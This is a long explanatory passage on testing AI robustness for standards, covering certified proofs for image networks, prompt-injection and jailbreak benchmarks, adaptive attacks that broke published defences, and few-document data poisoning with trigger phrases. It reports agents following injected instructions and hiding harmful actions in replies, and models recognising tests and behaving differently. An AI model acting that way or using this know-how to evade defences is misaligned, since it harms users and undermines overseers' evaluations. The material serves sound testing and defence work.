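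That last result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the two models gave opposite answers on each picture. Whenever one agreed with a person the other did not, so the average had to be close to 50 per cent. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other RobustBench models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Robust models capture part of what people see, but an attacker who can design a whole picture can still find many that people recognise and a robust model gets wrong.

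### Small photographs and real products

An obvious objection to using these benchmarks in a standard is that their task differs from what a smart product does. The benchmarks test how well a model sorts tiny photographs into categories such as frogs and lorries. A door lock's camera produces larger images, its model returns a match score, and a burglar cannot change individual pixels inside it. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in use, because the image changes it permits may not represent realistic threats.

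This is a valid objection to copying a RobustBench score into a lock standard, because a buyer cannot learn from a figure of 73.71 per cent on CIFAR-10 how often a stranger can open a door. It is a weaker objection to adopting the method, because a laboratory can replace the photographs and the permitted changes. For the lock, the laboratory could collect pictures of strangers, apply the spectacle-frame limit described earlier, and count how many pictures reach the threshold for opening.

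The laboratory would also have to change the attack. AutoAttack's second loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, and the targeted version also uses the fourth-highest. A model that returns one match score, or only "resident" or "stranger", has too few scores for either. The laboratory could apply APGD directly to the match score, and Square Attack needs little change because it only requires a score it can improve. Someone would have to validate the modified attack before a standard relied on it, because Croce and Hein's results for more than 50 models do not apply to it.

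The small photographs remain useful for checking the laboratory's own attacks. RobustBench offers more than 80 trained models to download, with published scores. Before testing a lock, a laboratory could attack several of these models and compare its results with the published scores. If it measured a score of 85 per cent for a model listed at 73.71 per cent, its attack would be too weak, and any lock that had passed the attack would need testing again. This check takes a few hours of computing and would catch faults like the one Cinà and colleagues found in ART.

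A laboratory could also save money on physical tests by running the adapted digital attack first and rejecting weak models before printing any spectacles, since failure against small pixel changes is a strong sign of wider weakness. A model that passes would still need to be tested with the printed spectacles, because the digital attack leaves out the camera, the lighting and the angle of the face.

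## When can resistance be proved instead of tested?

A laboratory can prove that a model resists attack if the laboratory can describe every permitted change mathematically, and if the model is small or was trained to make such a proof possible. Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft meet these conditions. Large language models do not, and the face-recognition lock meets them only in part.

A proof covers every permitted change to an input, not only those tried by an attack such as AutoAttack, so no later attack within the same limits can overturn it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. A model's true robust accuracy therefore lies between its certified accuracy and its measured accuracy under attack.

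A proof of this kind covers one input at a time, so a laboratory still has to choose a fair sample of photographs. It also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), points out that a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified range. If a lock mistakes a stranger for a resident, a certificate for that photograph guarantees that small changes to it will not correct the mistake.

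### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of a network can take. Here is a network with two inputs, in which ReLU keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose a positive f means "stranger". At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, f is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the attacker wants to bring it down to zero or below. The tester works through the network with two different budgets per input:

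| Quantity | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| f | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.1 |

The lower bound on f is the lowest value of the first term minus the highest value of the second. With a budget of 0.1, f stays positive, so no permitted change can fool the network. With a budget of 0.3, the lower bound is −0.2, which does not prove resistance, although the true minimum of f is 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines the first term's value at x1 = 0.7 with the second term's value at x1 = 1.3, and no single input has both.

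A method is sound if it never "proves" something false, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. There are two ways to close the gap:

- Branching splits the problem into smaller ones. If the tester treats x1 from 0.7 to 1 and x1 from 1 to 1.3 separately, the lower bound on f is 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof.
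- Tighter bounds keep track of how each term depends on the inputs. If the tester replaces the second ReLU with a straight line that is never below it, the x1 in the two terms largely cancels out, and the lower bound rises to 0.35 without any branching.

The best current tools do both. Branching makes them complete, but the work can double with every ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, so thirty of these could produce more than a billion cases.

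Developers can make proof easier by using the bounds in training, which is called certified training. It uses the worst value that the bounds allow, which may overstate the danger, while adversarial training uses the worst change that an attack has found and may understate it. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write that the leading certified training methods still rely on simple interval bounds, even though tighter ones exist.

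### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing suits models that are too large for these calculations. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote. A small change to the input barely affects the vote, because the noisy copies of two similar photographs largely overlap. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the distance within which the vote cannot change:

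R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If pB is 1 − pA, the formula shortens to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

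This radius is an L2 distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, an attacker can change every colour value by about five shades and stay within the radius. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows a change of less than one shade per value. Printed spectacles that change a tenth of the larger photograph by 100 shades produce a distance of about 48, roughly forty times the radius.

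The guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, because the tester estimates the probabilities from a sample. In one set of experiments, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 10,000 noisy copies per picture and accepts a 0.1 per cent risk of error. If the lower bound on pA falls below one half, the model abstains. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies received the same label, the lower bound on pA would be 0.9993, so with the noise used (σ = 0.25) the radius could not exceed 0.80.

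The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, which is the network together with the noise and the vote. A lock maker who installs only the network loses the guarantee. To keep it, the lock has to run the network many times for each visitor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that replaces much of the sampling with calculation and speeds up certification nearly tenfold.

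### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Developers can also build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate L, called its Lipschitz constant. For L2 distances, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. Computing it takes a single run of the network and no sampling.

Brau and colleagues show that a large lead doesn't prove resistance unless L is known. On one photograph, an ordinary network's winning score led by 10.2, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. On the same photograph, a network with a limit of L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

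### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare proof tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a range of permitted inputs, a property to prove and a time limit.

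The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108, and its developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show what it could handle:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
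| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to solve. All 18 problems for the largest network were solved, but some of them let the attacker change only a single pixel. The type of network and the range of permitted inputs matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

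Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers, which included missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94 and nnenum received 58. The winner received one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Some errors probably went unnoticed, because when the organisers don't know the right answer, they can reject a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so the competition was a weak check on these proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt its result here.

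Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because the mathematics applies to exact numbers and computers round them. Brau and colleagues describe a test of a published certification program that had certified a model on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits. Attacks within the certified distance succeeded more often than would be possible if all those certificates were correct.

A standard that accepts proofs therefore has to cover the tools as well. It could require the same result from two independent tools, or require a tool to write out its proof in a form that a simple, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name the second option as a long-term goal for the competition. The laboratory also has to verify the exact version of the model that goes into the lock.

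### Certified accuracy today

The L-infinity figures below come from Ladner and colleagues. The L2 figures come from *LipNeXt* by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), who built networks with up to two billion parameters and a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

| Photographs and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
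| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| Tiny ImageNet, L-infinity 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The highest certified accuracy in the table is for a very small budget, which lets an attacker change each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by less than one shade.

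At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49 per cent, about half the 73.71 per cent that RobustBench's leading model scores under attack. Weak proof tools explain very little of this difference. The tool ran out of time on only 1.34 per cent of the photographs, so the certified model's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83 per cent. The certified model is less accurate even without an attack, misclassifying more than four in ten unaltered photographs. A lock maker would have good reason to prefer the unproved model, even though a better attack may lower its score.

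Progress in certified training has stalled at a budget of 8/255. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods with equal care, they found little difference between them. They also found that developers commonly tune their settings on the test photographs, which inflates the published results.

A smaller gap remains when the same model is both attacked and certified. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a smoothed detector resisted between 91.4 and 100 per cent of attacks in four tests, while its certified accuracy was between 59.4 and 81.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because the resistance figures leave out inputs the detector misclassified before the attack. The attacks were also prepared on a different model, so stronger attacks might narrow the gap.

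### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard on formal methods, sets out how an organisation should choose, apply and manage proofs of robustness. The 2022 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, divides an assessment into three main steps. The organisation describes the network in a precise mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method, which gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

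The organisation must also use clearly defined attributes to specify the domain, which is the set of inputs the network should handle. One of the draft's examples, which would suit the door lock, specifies faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70 per cent of the face visible, and notes the camera angles beyond which performance declines.

ISO/IEC distinguishes four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability is the closest to resistance to attack. To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, an organisation "shall" express a stability property, either as a yes-or-no question about a fixed threshold or as a search for the largest stable domain. The work continues through design, validation, deployment and operation, so a single proof before sale is not enough.

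This gives a laboratory a sound procedure, but whoever writes the door-lock standard still has to decide which changes are permitted, what share of photographs needs a proof, and how to treat inconclusive answers. Counting inconclusive answers as failures is safer, since otherwise a maker could benefit from a model too complicated to analyse.

### Where proof is usable now

Proof works best for small networks whose inputs are a few measurements with known limits. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems originally took days. The tools also found 47 counterexamples, each of which shows engineers a specific situation in which the network breaks a rule.

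Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Engineers can require that a small error in the sensor readings change the prediction only slightly. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in this benchmark. The winner also solved all 50 problems about an adaptive cruise control, proving 34 and finding counterexamples to the other 16. These research benchmarks show that the method is feasible, but not that a regulator has approved a product because of it. A proof about a controller also depends on the model of the machine it controls. Two tools solved all 80 problems in a benchmark on a small drone, but the benchmark used a neural network to approximate the drone's real motion.

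For cameras, proof is usable mainly for small pixel changes. The spectacles are a partial exception, because the set of images that differ only in the pixels under the frame is easy to describe mathematically. A proof over that set would cover every pattern anyone could print on the frame, which physical trials cannot do. But it would apply to only one photograph and one position of the frame, and would not cover shadows and reflections. If about 1,000 pixels in a 100-by-100 picture can take any value, today's bounds would often be too loose to prove anything. A lock maker could more realistically seek proofs for a small network that reads a few values from a depth sensor, and test the camera model by attacking it.

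Resistance cannot yet be proved for large language models. The winner left more than a third of the problems on small vision transformers unsolved, although these models had fewer than 80,000 parameters and each pixel could change by only one shade. Large language models have billions of parameters. Their attention layers, which relate each word to the others, have no fixed limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer against input changes comparable in size to those certified for older image networks.

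Besides size, another obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical description of all the ways to phrase a malicious instruction. One competition benchmark on text avoids this problem by using a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The tools then check how a network of about 4,000 parameters classifies the lists inside a box drawn around some rewordings of each sentence. The winning tool proved 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof does not cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be a list that no real sentence produces.

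## How are language models and agents tested against attack?

Testers give a language model a task, place hostile text where an attacker could put it, and check whether the model says or does what the attacker wants. The result is an attack success rate, as with image models. But no perturbation budget limits what the attacker may write, so the rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and how many times they could try.

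Jailbreaks and prompt injections need separate tests because a jailbreak comes from the model's user, while an indirect prompt injection comes from an outsider who plants text in an email, web page or file. Injection is most dangerous with agents because they can send messages, run programs or, in some homes, operate a door lock.

### Why text has no perturbation budget

If an attack can change a photograph only slightly, the right answer stays the same and the attack has a limited range of images to search. Limiting the size of the change doesn't work the same way for text, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two requests with the same meaning may have no words in common. Someone writing a hostile email also has no original to stay close to. A threat model for text therefore has to limit where the attacker can write, what the attacker knows, and how many attempts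 the attacker gets.

Attacks are also harder to find for language models than for image models. An attack on an image can follow the gradient in small steps, but an attack on text can't change a word by a small amount. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that gradient attacks on text are still unreliable and that skilled people routinely outperform automated attacks. On images, automated attacks outperform people. Drafters of standards therefore have no automatic minimum test for language models that is as dependable as AutoAttack is for image models.

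### How a test is built

AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection test from ETH Zurich, simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases, each pairing an ordinary task with an attacker's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 such pairs, so a standard that cites AgentDojo has to name the version.

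Public competitions use a similar design but let people write the attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The table gives an example from each test.

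| Part of the test | AgentDojo | Gray Swan competition |
|---|---|---|
| User's task | Summarise unread emails and forward the summary | Check for urgent emails |
| Attacker's goal | Send the user's calendar to an outside server | Hide an email about a critical deadline |
| Where hostile text enters | Marked places in emails, files and other data | One marked place in an email, file or web page |
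| Attempts | One per combination | As many as participants want to make |
| Judging | A program checks what changed, such as whether an email went out | A program checks the action, and usually a language model checks the reply |

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is unable to do what the attacker wants. An agent that cannot export a calendar, for example, will not export one for an attacker. With AgentDojo, testers can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request.

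Testers also need to count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for agents' actions, measures both security and task completion. It also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some instructions from third parties are helpful, so an agent cannot do well by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

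### Errors by automatic judges

A program can check whether money left an account, but not whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. Testers usually have another language model judge such answers, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of them. Nasr and colleagues warn that an automated attack designed to raise the judge's score may find text that misleads the judge without making the tested model do anything harmful. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

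A judge's small error rates matter most when the model resists attacks well. Suppose 50 of 10,000 attacks succeed, or 0.5 per cent. If the judge identifies all 50 but wrongly counts 1 per cent of the failed attacks as successes, it adds about 100 false successes, and the laboratory reports a success rate of 1.5 per cent.

Using several judges reduces this problem. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried to jailbreak three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of five models then reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. The panel removes false alarms but cannot recover successes that the first judge missed, because it never sees them. A laboratory would also need people to read a random sample of the apparent failures.

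### Fixed attacks measure the past

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero after testing with either a fixed set of known attacks or an automated attack not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computation. They used three automated methods: gradient-based optimisation, training a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they succeed, and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts.

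| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
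| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. A laboratory that used only those attacks would have passed all three defences.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. Together they broke the defences in all of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search did so in 69 per cent. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is secure.

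The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences and chose whichever attack seemed most promising. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, reasoning that a defence should not depend on the attacker having few resources. This is a reasonable way to test whether a defence can be broken, but a buyer may also want to know how hard it is to break. CEN, for example, grades lock cylinders by how many minutes of drilling they withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

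Government testers also found that fixed attacks can understate how vulnerable an agent is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published by CAISI in January 2025, describes tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for that model, which raised the rate to 81 per cent. They developed the attacks on one random group of office tasks and measured them on others, so the rise did not come from tailoring an attack to a single task. The attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack settings.

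CAISI first had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios. It also added more serious goals for the attacker, such as getting the agent to run a program from an unknown website or send all the user's files to a stranger. The agent often complied.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. Testers first grade how safely a system answers harmful requests made without any trick. They then repeat the test with widely known jailbreaks, grade the answers by the same rules, and report the difference as the "Resilience Gap", overall and for each type of harm. The benchmark has versions for text and for text with images. None of the 39 models tested did as well under attack as without it. In *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers text, no system received the top grade, "Excellent", and three received "Very Good".

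A standard could use this benchmark to reject systems that fail against known jailbreaks. A good grade is weaker evidence, because a serious attacker will write a new jailbreak. The gap between a system's grades with and without jailbreaks can mislead on its own, since a system that already answers many harmful requests can't get much worse under attack. A buyer would need both grades, but MLCommons has withheld the systems' names in this version.

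Tests that use known attacks can also miss what happens in a longer conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, notes that AILuminate uses single requests. When Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages, the difference in success rates ranged from −35 to +55 percentage points across models. A laboratory therefore can't estimate one rate from the other. The same objection applies to the fixed question sets used for China's GB/T 45654-2025.

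### What a public competition adds

In the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate throughout, so the participants had not run out of weaknesses to find.

These rates depend on how the organisers counted. Participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The success rate was 3.2 per cent of all attempts, or 12.8 per cent of submissions. The ranking also does not show how many scenarios a model failed in. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts, but participants succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

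In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Hiding the action matters when the user could still undo the damage. For an assistant that can open the front door, a standard should use the higher figure, because a burglar could get in before the user reads the reply.

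Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-step attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers rarely do. But many participants were inexperienced, which lowered the average success rate. A skilled attacker could succeed more than 0.5 per cent of the time, so a standard should not treat these rates as an upper limit.

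The most useful finding for drafters is that a laboratory that collects its attacks from weak models will overestimate the security of strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern and argues that security tests have to keep changing.

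### How the number of attempts changes the result

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so a success rate per attempt is of little use unless the threat model specifies how many attempts the attacker gets.

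Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, while the formula gives almost 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. The formula gives 86 per cent after ten attempts.

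The reason is that an average combines easy and hard scenarios. Suppose an attack works 4 per cent of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 2 per cent, from which the formula predicts success in 87 per cent of scenarios after 100 attempts, but the true figure is about 49 per cent. The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed. A laboratory should therefore make the repeated attempts and report the result for each scenario. Another reason CAISI recommends separate figures for each harmful task is that sending a harmless email should not count the same as running a malicious program.

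The formula is still useful for setting a limit on the success rate per attempt. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts below 5 per cent, that rate must be below about 0.05 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 5,840 attempts without a success. Making that many attempts in a short time requires a program rather than a team of human attackers.

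### What developers reported in 2026

AI developers publish some of these figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions because they worked on many models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
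| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. The gap is large, but the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against prompt injection, and the other developers' models in their public versions, with any safeguards those include. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it covered.

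Even a benchmark built from recent attacks quickly becomes outdated. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the previous version. On the September version, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, that rate rose to 4.8 per cent.

The results of Anthropic's coding tests depend heavily on how strong the attacker is. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of successful attempts and the number of scenarios with at least one success, for models that reasoned before answering and had no special protection.

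| Model | Earlier attacker | Scenarios | Stronger attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst, although the model had not changed. A standard with a pass mark of 5 per cent would have passed it in the first test and failed it by a wide margin in the second. Anthropic considers the second test much harsher than real conditions because Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. That is a fair reason not to treat 90.93 per cent as a forecast, but the ranking of the models also changed, so the first test was a poor guide to which model would resist attack best.

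The figures for Fable 5.1 also describe a system that includes a second model. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 per cent of requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the remaining 2,826. Adding a second filter, which looks for injected instructions in what the model reads, lowered the system's attack success rate from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

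Small differences in settings can make such comparisons unreliable. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled as tests without reasoning in earlier system cards had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. A test report for a standard would have to record the settings, the filters and the model that actually answered.

### Leaked tests and models that recognise them

A developer can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it. The model then resists the attacks it has seen, so its score is a poor measure of how well it resists new ones. Gray Swan limits this by publishing the competition's software but keeping most of the attacks private. However, it gives each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models. If the developer trains on them, a later test with the same attacks will overstate the improvement.

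Reused attacks can also make a model look worse than its rivals. Anthropic says that models targeted in a competition usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because participants tailored the attacks to them, so it reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. Its browser tests use 110 scenarios that it keeps out of training. A standards laboratory could likewise keep its scenarios secret and replace any that become public.

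A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during automated tests of its general behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the evidence suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. The share was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

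These percentages do not come from prompt-injection tests, where noticing the simulation could make an agent either harder or easier to attack. An agent that notices it is in a fake bank might refuse a transfer that it would make in a real one, or make the transfer because no real money is involved. A laboratory could check for this effect by running the same attacks in a crude simulation and in a realistic one. If the success rates differ, the rate from the realistic simulation is the better guide to how the agent would behave in real use.

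### ISO/IEC 42119 and red teaming

International drafters are writing common procedures for these tests in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2 in November 2025, which explains how to apply an existing series on software testing to AI. Part 7 is to cover red teaming and, according to its scope, will include guidance on terms, on identifying risks and ways to attack, and on planning and carrying out the work. The guidance is to be "technology-agnostic", so the same text would apply to a language model and a face-recognition lock, and is unlikely to give detailed instructions for either.

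ISO/IEC registered Part 7 as a project on 15 April 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still lists it as an approved work item, an early stage with no draft for national members to vote on. Part 8 will cover systems that take in and produce text. Singapore proposed it to standardise benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to SmartCitiesWorld. It is meant to contain both requirements and guidance, including on how to interpret results, and a working group has prepared a draft. But ISO/IEC intends Part 8 to build on Part 7, which is unfinished.

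In the United States, CAISI was still asking companies in January 2026 how they measure the security of agents, MeriTalk reported. The European draft prEN 18282 has only about a page on threats to generative models. A drafter who needs a test procedure now would have to write one. It could use AgentDojo's scenario format, CAISI's held-out tasks and repeated attempts, and human attackers, as in the competitions.

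## How can a tester find poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and leaks?

A tester can find some of these faults, but usually only with the maker's help, because the evidence is in the training data, the model's parameters or the list of people whose records the maker used. The tests described so far, which look for an input that makes the model fail, rarely reveal a backdoor because the tester does not know which trigger to try. They do not reveal leaks, because a model can resist every altered input and still disclose whose photographs it learned from.

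### How few documents it takes to poison a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The paper is a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share, such as 0.1 per cent. Large models looked safer on that measure, because 0.1 per cent of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

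The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one and continued with a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments), so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

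The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

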